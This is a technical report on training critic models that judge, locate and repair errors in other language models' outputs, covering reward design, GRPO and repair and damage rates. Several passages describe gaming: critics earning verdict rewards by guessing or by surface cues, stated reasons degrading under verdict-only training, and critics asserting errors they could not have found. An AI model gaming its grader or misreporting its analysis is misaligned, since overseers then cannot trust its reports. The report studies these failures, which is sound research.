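# Critic models for language-model outputs: training them to judge, locate, explain and repair errors

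## What a critic model reads and what it writes

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and another model's answer, then writes an assessment of that answer, called a critique. The model that wrote the answer is the generator (many papers call it the actor or the policy). After reading the critique, the generator writes a new answer, called the revision. Researchers call the whole process refinement. They train critics both to improve a generator's final answers and to help people supervise work that is too long or too hard to check unaided. The first experiments, in 2022, were meant to help with supervision.

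### One turn of the loop

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop with four symbols. The generator receives a question x and produces an answer y, including its reasoning. The critic reads x and y and produces a critique c. The generator then reads x, y and c and produces a revision y′. During training, a checker with access to the reference answer can mark both y and y′, but in ordinary use there is no checker, and the critic has to work from the question and the answer alone.

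Suppose the question is: "A shop receives 6 boxes of 12 eggs, and 9 eggs break. How many whole eggs are left?" The generator writes two steps. Step 1 is 6 × 12 = 72. Step 2 is 72 + 9 = 81, and the generator gives 81 as its answer. A full critique of this solution would have four parts:

- Verdict: incorrect.
- Location: step 2.
- Reason: the step adds the 9 broken eggs to the total, but broken eggs reduce the number of whole ones.
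- Fix: keep the 72 from step 1 and subtract 9 from it.

With this text in its prompt, the generator can leave step 1 alone, compute 72 − 9 and answer 63.

Real critics vary in how much of this they write. The critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews computer programs. It writes an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, suggestions for improvement and a final judgement of correct or incorrect. The loop ends when it judges a program correct. The critic in *CRITIC-R1* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the egg example. It reviews systems that look up documents before answering a question, and it must give a verdict, a location, a reason and a fix, each exactly once and in that order. The verdict may also be "unsure", and the location may be a particular retrieved document, such as the third one. This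 report calls a critic that writes all four parts a diagnostic critic.

One turn of the loop takes more compute than a single answer because it requires three outputs (an answer, a critique and a revision). Xi and colleagues therefore compare K runs of the loop with 3K independent answers to the same question.

### Four kinds of evaluator

Critics belong to a larger family of models that evaluate answers, and most of the others output numbers. The oldest kind in common use is the scalar reward model, which gives a whole answer one score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard training method. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the model learns to score the chosen one higher by minimising

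loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores enters the loss, so a score has no fixed meaning by itself. It serves to rank answers to the same prompt.

A correct/incorrect classifier, usually called an outcome reward model in the literature, is trained on individual answers, each labeled right or wrong, and outputs the probability that an answer is right. The labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still labeled right.

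A process reward model scores every step of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that developers give those scores two meanings. In some models the score measures whether the step itself is correct, while in others it estimates how likely a solution that continues from that step is to end in the right answer. The two can differ because a valid step may not help to reach the answer.

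The table shows what each evaluator might return for the egg solution. The numbers are invented.

| Evaluator | Output | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | −1.3 | Sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score |
| Correct/incorrect classifier | 4% chance of being right | Reject the answer and sample another |
| Process reward model | Step 1: 0.97; step 2: 0.05 | Keep step 1 and sample a new continuation |
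| Diagnostic critic | Incorrect; step 2; it adds the broken eggs; subtract 9 from 72 | Give the text to the generator and ask for a revision |

A generator can use a single score to decide whether to try again and a step score to decide where to restart, but neither score shows what to do differently. Xiao and colleagues give this as their reason for adding the other three fields. They sorted one question-answering system's errors and found failures in retrieval, reasoning and the final wording of answers, which need different repairs.

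Xie and colleagues found some direct evidence that explaining a failure helps more than only reporting it. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their generator solved 7.88% of problems at the first attempt. It solved 8.97% when given the raw output of the failed tests, and 11.76% when given a critique of the program that a model had written from that output. Both conditions used the same information, but the second also used an extra round of generation.

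Critics and reward models overlap. Liu and colleagues describe generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. The critique serves mainly to improve the score, whereas a critic in the sense used here writes for a reader who will act on the text. Findings differ on whether writing a critique improves scoring. Liu and colleagues find that in some reasoning tasks generative reward models typically beat purely numerical ones built on the same base model, though they evaluate more slowly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that generative reward models tend to do worse than numerical ones on reward-model benchmarks. The first comparison is probably more relevant to critics because it holds the base model fixed and concerns reasoning.

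### The other meaning of "critic"

Reinforcement learning had its own meaning for "critic" long before language models wrote critiques. In actor-critic methods, the critic is a value network, a model that predicts from a partly finished output how much reward is still to come. Training algorithms subtract this prediction from the reward the output actually earned, to see whether it did better or worse than expected. A value network outputs one number per token (a word or part of a word), and the generator never receives those numbers as input.

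The two senses of "critic" are easy to confuse because both appear in the same papers. Xi and colleagues call their setting a "two-player actor-critic interaction", but they train their critic with an algorithm that has no value network. Xie and colleagues tried using value networks to train their critic, and found that the estimates of critique quality were noisy and the training was unstable. In this report, "critic" always means the model that writes critiques.

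### How training changes a critic

Most critics go through supervised fine-tuning first. The developer collects example critiques, each paired with the question and answer it discusses, and adjusts the model's parameters φ to make those texts more probable. In the notation above, training minimises

loss = −log π(c | x, y),

averaged over the examples, where π(c | x, y) is the probability that the model assigns to critique c. This teaches format and manner quickly. But the loss measures only how closely the model reproduces the example text. A critique that finds the same mistake in different words gets no credit for it, and one that copies the usual phrasing but names the wrong step loses very little.

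Reinforcement learning replaces the example with a score. The critic writes a critique of its own, some procedure assigns it a reward, and the update makes critiques with high rewards more probable. A policy-gradient method does this by moving the parameters in the direction

A × ∇ log π(c | x, y).

The gradient ∇ log π points towards parameter values that make the sampled critique more likely. The advantage A sets the size and sign of the step, so the update makes the critique more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. Using the raw reward as A would give the right direction on average, but the updates would be very noisy. Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward for this input, reduces the noise without changing the average direction.

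Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a value network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without one. A value network is usually about as large as the model in training, so it costs a lot of memory, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the end. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares them with each other:

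advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

*DeepSeekMath* applied this to mathematical solutions, sampling 64 per question. Xie and colleagues apply it to critiques, so each member of the group is a different critique of the same answer. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of the egg solution, the generator makes one revision from each, and the reward is 1 if the revised answer is 63 and 0 otherwise.

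| Critique | Revised answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect; step 2 adds the broken eggs; subtract them | 63 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Correct | 81 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect; step 1 should use 10 eggs per box | 69 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Incorrect; something is off in step 2 | 81 | 0 | −0.58 |

The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful critique gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 and the others each get −0.25 ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. If all four had succeeded or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and the critic would learn nothing from the group. Xie and colleagues consider this a benefit because it concentrates training on problems where the quality of the critique affects the result.

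The vague critique in the last row of the table gives the right verdict and identifies the right step, yet it receives the same penalty as the critique that approved a wrong answer. In this basic form, GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, so the update cannot favour the good parts of a critique over the bad ones. The penalty also depends partly on luck, since the generator might have used the vague hint to correct the answer on another try. Much of the work on critic training consists of finding rewards that distinguish such cases.

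GRPO usually limits the update in two ways. It keeps PPO's clipping rule, which removes the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set proportion in one round. It also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, often the version produced by supervised fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues first run a short round of supervised fine-tuning so that their critic reliably produces the four fields, because they cannot score a verdict or a location that they cannot find in the text.

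### Repairs, damage and the resulting accuracy

A critique can do harm. If the critic gives a verdict of "incorrect" on a correct answer, which is a false alarm, the generator may obediently replace a right answer with a wrong one. Two rates describe the outcome. The repair rate r is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision. The damage rate d is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. If a is the accuracy before revision, then a fraction a of the answers start out right and 1 − d of those survive, while a fraction 1 − a start out wrong and r of those recover. So

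new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived this relation in *Confidence v.s. Critique* for models that revise their own answers, using 1 − d and r as their two measures. The relation holds for any revision procedure, with or without a separate critic.

Suppose the generator's initial accuracy is a = 0.60 and revision repairs a fraction r = 0.20 of its errors. If revision also damages a fraction d = 0.05 of the correct answers, the new accuracy is 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65. With d = 0.15, it is 0.51 + 0.08 = 0.59, so revision lowers accuracy even though it still repairs a fifth of the errors. The break-even damage rate is r(1 − a)/a, which is about 0.13 for these values of a and r. At a = 0.90 and the same repair rate, it is about 0.02, so the critic of a more accurate generator must damage a smaller fraction of correct answers to avoid lowering accuracy.

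Yang and colleagues measured this effect on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. When asked to reconsider its answers, Llama3-8B-Instruct damaged 8.3% of its right ones, but its accuracy still rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it repaired 44.9% of its many wrong ones. GPT-4 Turbo damaged only 3.2% of its right answers, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The repair and damage rates also tend to rise and fall together. A prompt that urged Llama3-8B-Instruct to look for mistakes raised its average repair rate over three benchmarks from 29.3% to 48.7%, but also raised its damage rate from 9.1% to 32.2%.

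The difference accumulates over several rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same relation to each round. If r and d stayed constant, accuracy would approach r/(r + d) from any starting point. With r = 0.20, that limit is 0.80 for d = 0.05 and about 0.57 for d = 0.15.

Some papers report repairs and damage as shares of all outputs, while others report repairs as a share of the outputs that were wrong and damage as a share of those that were right, so their rates can't be compared directly. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses both conventions and labels them. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B revised its answers to 1,319 GSM8K problems, correcting 381 wrong answers and making 44 right answers wrong. Those 44 are 3.3% of all answers but 19.1% of the 230 that had been right.

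Xie and colleagues are less clear. They define their two figures as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right programs, but the numbers add up only as shares of all programs (7.88 + 4.73 − 0.85 = 11.76). Dividing the repairs by the initially wrong share, 1 − a, and the damage by the initially right share, a, gives their trained critic a repair rate of about 5% and a damage rate of about 11%, although the printed 0.85 suggests almost no damage. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, with a printed figure of 3.03, spoiled about 38% of the initially correct programs.

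## What a correctness reward teaches and what it leaves out

Repair and damage rates measure a critic after training. During training, the developer has to score critiques numerically, and the easiest score to obtain comes from an answer key.

### Three rewards in one notation

As before, x is the question, y the generator's answer, c the critique and y′ a revision. Let z(y) be 1 if the final answer in y matches the reference (or, for a program, if it passes its tests) and 0 otherwise. Let v(c) be 1 if the verdict in c is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect". Then:

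- Answer-correctness reward, for a generator: R_answer(y) = z(y).
- Verdict reward, for a critic: R_verdict(c) = 1 if v(c) = z(y), and 0 otherwise.
- Refinement reward, for a critic: R_refine(c) = the average of z(y′) over m revisions that the generator writes after reading x, y and c.

All three rewards can be computed with only an answer key. The verdict reward depends on a single word of the critique. The refinement reward depends on the whole critique, but only through its effect on one generator's revised answer.

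Rewarding a model for correct answers does not reliably teach it to judge solutions, so critic training may still be needed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps on mathematics problems, once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward for correctly judging their own solutions. Each trained model then judged solutions written by a different model. The answer reward changed verdict accuracy by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 points for the models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, while the verdict reward changed it by +16.7, +5.9 and +5.0 points. For the largest model, accuracy was nearly the same with the answer reward (68.8%) as with the verdict reward (69.5%).

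Transfer in the other direction, from judging to solving, was stronger. The models that practised only judging solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems on average over six benchmarks, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the models that practised solving. A model can evidently learn a good deal of mathematics from a plain right/wrong label, but none of these models had to explain an error.

### Four critiques of one wrong answer

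In the egg example, the generator answered 81 instead of 63, so z(y) = 0. Suppose a critic writes the four critiques below and the generator makes eight revisions from each. The revision counts are invented. The last two columns show the GRPO advantages, the first using only the verdict reward and the second using the sum of the two rewards.

| Critique | Verdict reward | Refinement reward | Advantage, verdict only | Advantage, sum |
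|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect; step 2 adds the broken eggs; subtract 9 from 72 | 1 | 8/8 = 1 | +0.58 | +1.11 |
| Incorrect; step 1 gets 6 × 12 wrong; multiply again | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
| Incorrect; check your work more carefully | 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | +0.58 | +0.26 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.62 |

When the reward depends only on the verdict, critiques that correctly reject a solution earn the same reward whether they identify the real error, invent one or give empty advice, so the update reinforces all three equally. Once the critic labels that solution "incorrect" every time, it learns nothing more from the example, however bad its reasons are.

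The refinement reward scores the first critique highest. It does not separate the invented error from the vague advice, because a bad critique can still lead the generator to rework the problem and find the real mistake. It would also give full reward to a critique that simply stated the answer, 63. The reward measures how useful a critique is to a particular generator, which is related to, but different from, whether the critique is true. Developers of proof checkers, who have no revised answer to score, use a second model to check that each stated error exists.

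A critic can also earn the verdict reward without reading the solution. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *OmniVerifier-M1*, a paper on checking images, that guessing and superficial patterns are enough. If a share w of the training answers is wrong, a critic that always says "incorrect" earns an average reward of w. Balancing the data brings this to 0.5, but subtler cues can remain. For instance, if the wrong answers come mostly from hard problems, a critic can score well by judging the difficulty of the problem.

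In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to a model's reasons when training rewards only its verdict. Their models compare two responses to a prompt, list reasons and pick the better response. The researchers split human annotators' explanations into separate points and had another model count how many of these points appeared in each model's list. Before training, the lists covered 25.1% of the human points. Training on the verdict alone lowered this to 21.1%, while multiplying the verdict reward by a score for matching the human reasons raised it to 37.2%. The verdict reward rose almost identically in the two runs, so a developer tracking only that reward would have missed the difference. In the verdict-only run, reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% of all reasons.

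The rise to 37.2% is unsurprising, since the training rewarded something very close to the test. The fall is more informative. The same pattern appeared on creative-writing prompts annotated by a different group of people, where verdict-only training lowered coverage from 23.9% to 16.8%. Rewarding reasons also improved the verdicts. A 14-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 82.9% on two judging benchmarks, compared with 76.8% with the verdict reward alone. *Judging the Justification* (2026) builds on this result by ranking a model's judgements first by whether the verdict is right, and then, among judgements with the same verdict, by the quality of the argument.

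It is less clear how far this carries over to critics of mathematics or code. Length, tone and layout often predict which of two responses a person will prefer. They probably predict less well whether a proof step is valid, so a mathematics critic has fewer ways to reach the right verdict without finding the error.

### Right answers reached by luck

The scoring above treats z(y) as the truth about a solution, but z(y) depends only on the final answer. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes. The answer is right, but the method is invalid. A critic that writes "incorrect; digits cannot be cancelled" earns a verdict reward of 0, while one that writes "correct" earns 1, so training makes the accurate critique less likely.

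Solutions that reach the right final answer contain errors more often when the questions are harder. For the benchmark *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions from twelve open models, asked annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to find the first error in each, and kept only solutions on which three annotators agreed. Among solutions with a right final answer, the annotators found errors in 3.5% for GSM8K's school arithmetic, 18.8% for MATH's competition problems, and 32.2% and 51.8% for the Olympiad-level problems in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, respectively.

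These shares determine how much reward a critic loses by honestly reporting faulty reasoning. Suppose half the answers in the training data are right, and a perfect critic says "incorrect" whenever the reasoning contains an error. If 32.2% of the right answers rest on faulty reasoning, this critic's average verdict reward is 1 − 0.5 × 0.322 = 0.84. If 51.8% do, the average is 0.74. A critic that ignores the reasoning and somehow predicts whether the final answer is correct gets an average of 1.

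Training the generator doesn't necessarily remove faulty reasoning from the data. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the answer reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still came with faulty reasoning.

Not all of these errors matter equally. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) sorted 24 solutions that had a right answer and at least one reasoning error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model repaired it before concluding. Seven had errors in side claims, and another seven had calculation slips that could not change the conclusion. Only two lacked a valid argument for their answer. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used a panel of models to mark defects in solutions to the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students. Solutions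 from the model nemotron-3-super averaged 0.17 fatal defects when the answer was right and 2.31 when it was wrong. For recent models, then, a final-answer label seems to be a fair guide to whether the main argument holds, but it does not reliably show whether every step is correct.

Whether this noise matters depends on the critic's purpose. If the goal is only to raise final accuracy, approving a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning does no harm, and asking for a revision could make the answer wrong. If a person will rely on the reasoning, or the critic has to point to faulty steps, training on this label discourages the critic from reporting errors it has found. The critic could avoid the penalty by describing the flaw and still giving the verdict "correct", but the reward doesn't encourage that.

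### RefCritic: adding a reward for the revision

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with a verdict reward and then added a refinement reward, so their work is a useful test of what each reward contributes. Their two generators, each with 14 billion parameters, were Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a stronger reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training a Qwen model on outputs of its R1 model. Each critic started as a copy of the generator it would criticise.

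The training problems came from NuminaMath-1.5, which contains about 900,000. Tang and colleagues removed duplicates, proofs, multiple-choice questions, unsolvable problems, and problems that a smaller model solved in all or none of eight attempts. About 120,000 remained. For each, they sampled eight answers from the generator and kept at most one right and one wrong. This is stricter than balancing the total numbers of right and wrong answers, because a problem's difficulty is then a poor guide to which label is right.

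Supervised fine-tuning came first, on about 10,000 critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model, filtered to remove wrong verdicts and critiques that might give the solution away. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

R(c) = R_verdict(c) + λ R_refine(c),

where R_refine is set to 0 unless the answer is wrong and the critic says so, that is, unless z(y) = 0 and v(c) = 0. Without this condition, a critic could collect the refinement reward for a right answer that the generator merely copied out again. With it, the critic's only incentive to leave right answers alone comes from the verdict reward.

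Training ran for 600 steps with λ = 0, then 300 with λ = 1. Tang and colleagues chose this order to save computation, since the second stage needs eight critiques of each answer and eight revisions from each critique. A proof by Zhang and colleagues also supports this order. For a similar conditional reward, they show that the learning signal for explanations is bounded by a factor equal to the critic's verdict accuracy, so a critic that cannot yet tell correct answers from incorrect ones learns little about explaining errors.

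At test time, the generator revises its answer only if the critic labels it incorrect. The table shows percentage accuracy after one such round. AIME24 and AIME25 are the 2024 and 2025 editions of the competition.

| Generator and critic training | AIME25 | AIME24 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, no critique | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
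| + verdict reward | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| + verdict reward, trained for longer | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| + verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |
| **R1-distilled 14B**, no critique | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.3 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| + verdict reward | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
| + verdict reward, then both rewards | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, further training with a refinement reward raised the AIME25 score from 18.5 to 21.2. A critic that spent the extra steps on the verdict reward instead reached 19.6, so the refinement reward accounts for 1.6 of the 2.7 points gained. It accounts for 1.3 of 3.9 points on AIME24 and 2.1 of 4.3 on OlympiadBench. These gains are real but modest, and they took more computation per step. The final critic still leaves most errors in place. Its total gain of 6.8 points on AIME25 implies that revision repaired at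 least about 8% of wrong answers, and more if it also damaged some right ones.

With the R1-distilled generator, the second stage added 1.2 points on AIME25 and nothing on the other two benchmarks. Tang and colleagues did not compare it with equally long first-stage training for this model, so even the 1.2 points may come from longer training. The gain may be small because a strong generator needs less help correcting an answer once it knows the answer is wrong.

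After supervised fine-tuning, the Qwen critic reached 80.6% verdict accuracy on AIME25, up from 51.8% when the untrained model judged its own work, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Tang and colleagues conclude that a critic can judge well and still give useless advice. When they read the critiques, they found correct verdicts based on flawed analysis, and suggestions that mostly restated the problem.

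The 80.6% is hard to interpret, however, because Tang and colleagues balanced their training data but do not say whether they balanced this test. If the test answers were an ordinary sample from the generator, 85.6% of them were wrong, and a critic that always said "incorrect" would have scored higher than the trained one. The results for the R1-distilled model support their conclusion more firmly. That model was right about half the time, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would score about 51% even on an unbalanced test. Its fine-tuned critic scored 78.9%, and revision still raised accuracy by only about two points.

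Zheng and colleagues designed *ProcessBench*'s score to avoid this problem. A critic must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. If p is its accuracy on solutions with an error and q its accuracy on error-free ones, the score is the harmonic mean 2pq/(p + q), which is zero for a critic that marks every solution as wrong. Tang and colleagues trained their critics without step labels, so they used a separate model to extract the step number from each critique. Their Qwen critic averaged 68.0 over the four subsets, compared with 49.7 for the same model without critic training. Their R1-distilled critic averaged 77.1, up from 68.8. DeepCritic-7B, a smaller critic trained with step-level supervision, scored 65.6.

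So critics can learn to locate errors without any reward for location. But Tang and colleagues report this test only for the finished critics, so the gain could come from the fine-tuning examples, either reward, or longer outputs. The Qwen critic's average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during reinforcement learning. The comparison with DeepCritic also favors the R1-distilled critic, because its base model was already ahead before any critic training.

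### Critique-Coder: rewarding only the label

In *Critique-Coder* (ICLR 2026), Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) rewarded only the verdict. Their model reads a programming problem and a candidate program, writes a critique and ends with a verdict of "true" or "false". It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise.

Ruan and colleagues ran each program on up to 30 test cases and labeled it "true" if it passed more than 80% of them. They chose the loose threshold because correct programs sometimes ran out of time. But a program that fails one test in ten then counts as correct, much like a lucky right answer, and a critic that spots the bug loses its reward. They had also dropped all test cases longer than 200 tokens, so programs that fail only on large inputs could be labeled correct.

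The study turned 20% of the training problems into critique tasks and left the rest as ordinary programming tasks, where the reward is the share of tests passed. The comparison model trained on the same problems with no critique tasks.

| Average score on coding benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 48.0 |
| Programming tasks only | 45.7 | 49.8 |
| 20% critique tasks | 47.2 | 51.5 |

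LiveCodeBench, one of the benchmarks in this average, also served to select the best version of each model. Without it, the advantage from critique tasks is still about 1.2 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger. The smaller model also scored 4.0 points higher than its comparison model on four logic tasks unrelated to programming. The 4B average fell to 46.2 when critique tasks made up half the data, and to 44.5, slightly below the untrained model, when they made up all of it.

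These scores measure how well the model writes programs. Ruan and colleagues did not give its critiques to a generator, and they tested it as a judge only once. The 4B model wrote ten programs per problem and 64 critiques of each, and they picked the program with the most "true" labels. This brought no improvement. They suggest that the model learned to check its reasoning while writing a program, but cannot check a finished program without the reasoning behind it. Chen and colleagues got small gains from a similar procedure in mathematics, where adding their smallest model's verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench.

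### Whether diagnosis needs its own reward

Rewarding a critic only for correct verdicts can still teach it to help a generator. In *RefCritic*, verdict-only training raised accuracy after revision on AIME25 from 15.0% to 19.6% for Qwen2.5-14B, a larger gain than the refinement reward added afterwards. *Critique-Coder* suggests that practice at judging also improves a model's own problem-solving, which would make the verdict reward useful even if no one reads the critiques.

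But neither result shows that the verdict reward taught the critic to diagnose errors. In *RefCritic*'s procedure, the verdict decides which answers get a second attempt. A critic with better verdicts sends back more wrong answers and fewer right ones, which can raise accuracy even if its explanations are no better. Separating the two effects would require a control in which the generator receives only the verdict that its answer is incorrect, and Tang and colleagues report none. The refinement reward doesn't directly reward diagnosis either, because a critic also earns it when an error it invented prompts a lucky revision.

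The evidence better fits the weaker claim that a verdict reward teaches diagnosis to the extent that finding the error is the easiest way to get the verdict right. Tang and colleagues' pairing of right and wrong answers to the same problem encourages critics to find the error. Wang and colleagues' preference data offered easier ways to reach the right verdict, and the reasons given for the verdicts got worse. The most direct test would be to score the critics from each stage of *RefCritic* on *ProcessBench*, which would show whether the verdict reward alone improves error location.

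## Where example critiques for training come from

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only critiques that the model already writes some of the time. The supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it therefore has to teach the critic both a format and enough skill to earn its first rewards.

Example critiques can also teach a critic the right output format, and a bad format can by itself spoil the later training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to catch misread table values. When they started with reinforcement learning, the model produced malformed outputs, such as repeated tags around its verdict. They solved this by first fine-tuning it on 2,000 judgements from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

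An example critique has to be right about the error, but a model that could reliably write such critiques would not need the training. Developers therefore give the critique's writer an advantage that the finished critic won't have, such as expert knowledge, the right answer or several attempts. They can also create the error themselves, so they know where it is.

### Critiques written by people

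Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) took many of the training examples for *Shepherd* from internet forums. They treated a Stack Exchange or Reddit post as the question, a top-level comment as the answer and a reply to it as the critique. Many replies are jokes or follow-up questions, so the researchers looked for replies containing phrases such as "wrong" or "disagree", and for replies after which the writer edited the answer. As a rough check on accuracy, they required a reply that called an answer wrong to have a vote score above 2 and higher than the answer's.

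They also paid expert annotators to read a question, a candidate output and a correct output, and to describe the candidate's errors. This gave 1,317 usable examples at a quoted price of $8 each. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the combined total of about 8,000 examples from the two sources.

Human judges compared the resulting critic, Shepherd, with other models. Its win rate was 49.6% against ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 59.7% against SelFee, a critic of the same size trained on 178,000 examples from ChatGPT. So a small, carefully filtered set could beat a much larger one. But the judges rated how good the critiques looked, and no generator used them to revise its answers. Shepherd also gave more wrong verdicts than ChatGPT, although more of its critiques earned the top score. In one of the paper's examples, Shepherd correctly rejects an answer that some frogs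 eat fruit and vegetables. But its proposed correction, that some frogs live mainly on plants, makes the error worse, because the dataset's reference answer is that frogs eat insects.

### Critiques written with the answer in view

Later projects mostly replaced the annotators with a model but kept the correct output in front of the writer. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong solutions when it judged them unaided. Their method, SCRIT, works as follows:

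1. Seven models solve mathematics problems from a pool of 452,000. The researchers keep problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, which leaves 665,000 solutions, half of them wrong.
2. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reads a correct reference solution and notes its key ideas and likely pitfalls.
3. It checks another solution step by step, stops at the first error, gives a verdict and writes a correction.
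4. The same model judges the correction without seeing the reference. The critique survives only if this check finds no error, and 342,000 critiques (51.4%) do.
5. The researchers balance right and wrong solutions, which leaves 170,000 examples, and fine-tune the model to write the critiques with the reference removed from its input.

Tang and colleagues compared this with two other ways of producing critiques, using the same problems and solutions. In the table, correction accuracy is the share of solutions for which the critic's correction reaches the right answer. The location score resembles *ProcessBench*'s, but it also requires the critic to correct the solution, so it isn't comparable with the scores reported for *RefCritic*.

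| Source of the example critiques | Correction accuracy | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Model judges unaided | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Model inserts a bug, then criticises it | 49.0 | unstable |
| Model sees a reference solution (SCRIT) | 58.3 | 45.1 |

The averages combine very different results on two test sets. SCRIT raised correction accuracy from 39.7% to 50.0% on solutions chosen because they were wrong, but only from 61.7% to 62.9% on the untrained model's own solutions, which are closer to ordinary use. A critic that becomes more likely to reject solutions will improve on the first set but not necessarily on the second.

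A reference solution helps the writer of example critiques find errors. Yang and colleagues describe a model that misread the Soviet Union's 7 gold medals as silver. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, approved the response. When the prompt included the right answer, Sweden, the same judge rechecked the table and found that the 7 came from the wrong column. Xie and colleagues do something similar for programs by giving the writer the results of running the code.

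But the finished critic has to write the same text without the reference. Let a stand for the right answer that the writer saw. The student that best fits the examples then learns a mixture,

π(c | x, y) = Σₐ P(a | x, y) × π_writer(c | x, y, a),

where P(a | x, y) is the student's best guess about a from the question and the solution alone. For the egg problem the student can work out that a = 63, so the sum has one important term and the critique is well founded. For a problem it cannot solve, the student spreads its guesses over several answers. Each critique it samples still names a particular error in the writer's confident tone, because none of the examples ever expressed doubt. It has learned to assert something it couldn't have found.

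Tang and colleagues saw a symptom of this in their raw data, where some critiques approved every intermediate step and then declared the last one incorrect, evidently because the final answer differed from the reference. The check in step 4 is meant to remove such critiques. In a smaller run with 10,000 examples, leaving out the check lowered the location score from 40.2 to 37.2 and correction accuracy from 56.8% to 56.0%. The check also removes many critiques of hard problems. About 92% pass for GSM8K but only 27% for Olympiad problems. This probably limits the harm from relying on the reference, since the writer depends on it most for hard problems, but it also gives the critic less practice on them. The check tests whether the correction is sound, not whether a reader without the reference could have found the error.

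A more direct remedy is to control what the writer may mention. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used an expert model that knew which product a shopping agent was supposed to buy, but told it to write only what the agent could know from the screen, such as that a product doesn't come in the requested size. They didn't test this instruction separately. On customer-service tasks, though, taking the hidden information away from the expert lowered the trained agents' success by 7.5 points on average. This suggests that giving the expert the extra information is worth the risk.

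### Keeping critiques whose corrections succeed

An answer key can also serve as a filter after the critique exists. Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, had a model label each step of a solution, explain the label and, at the first error, continue with a correction from that step. They kept a critique of a wrong solution only if it found an error and the correction reached the right answer. For a right solution, they kept only critiques that found no error. In all other cases they sampled again, up to a fixed number of attempts. (Xiao and colleagues filter by agreement between teacher models.)

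The rule for right solutions discards a critique that correctly identifies faulty reasoning if the final answer is right, just as the verdict reward penalises it. Like the refinement reward, the rule for wrong solutions can accept a mistaken diagnosis if the correction succeeds. Zheng and colleagues checked samples of the surviving critiques by hand, and counted a critique of a wrong solution as valid if it named both the first wrong step and the reason. They found that 86% were valid for GSM8K and 85% for MATH, while 97% and 96% of the corrections were flawless. So about one in seven of these examples trains the critic on a false or misplaced diagnosis, even though the corrected answer is right.

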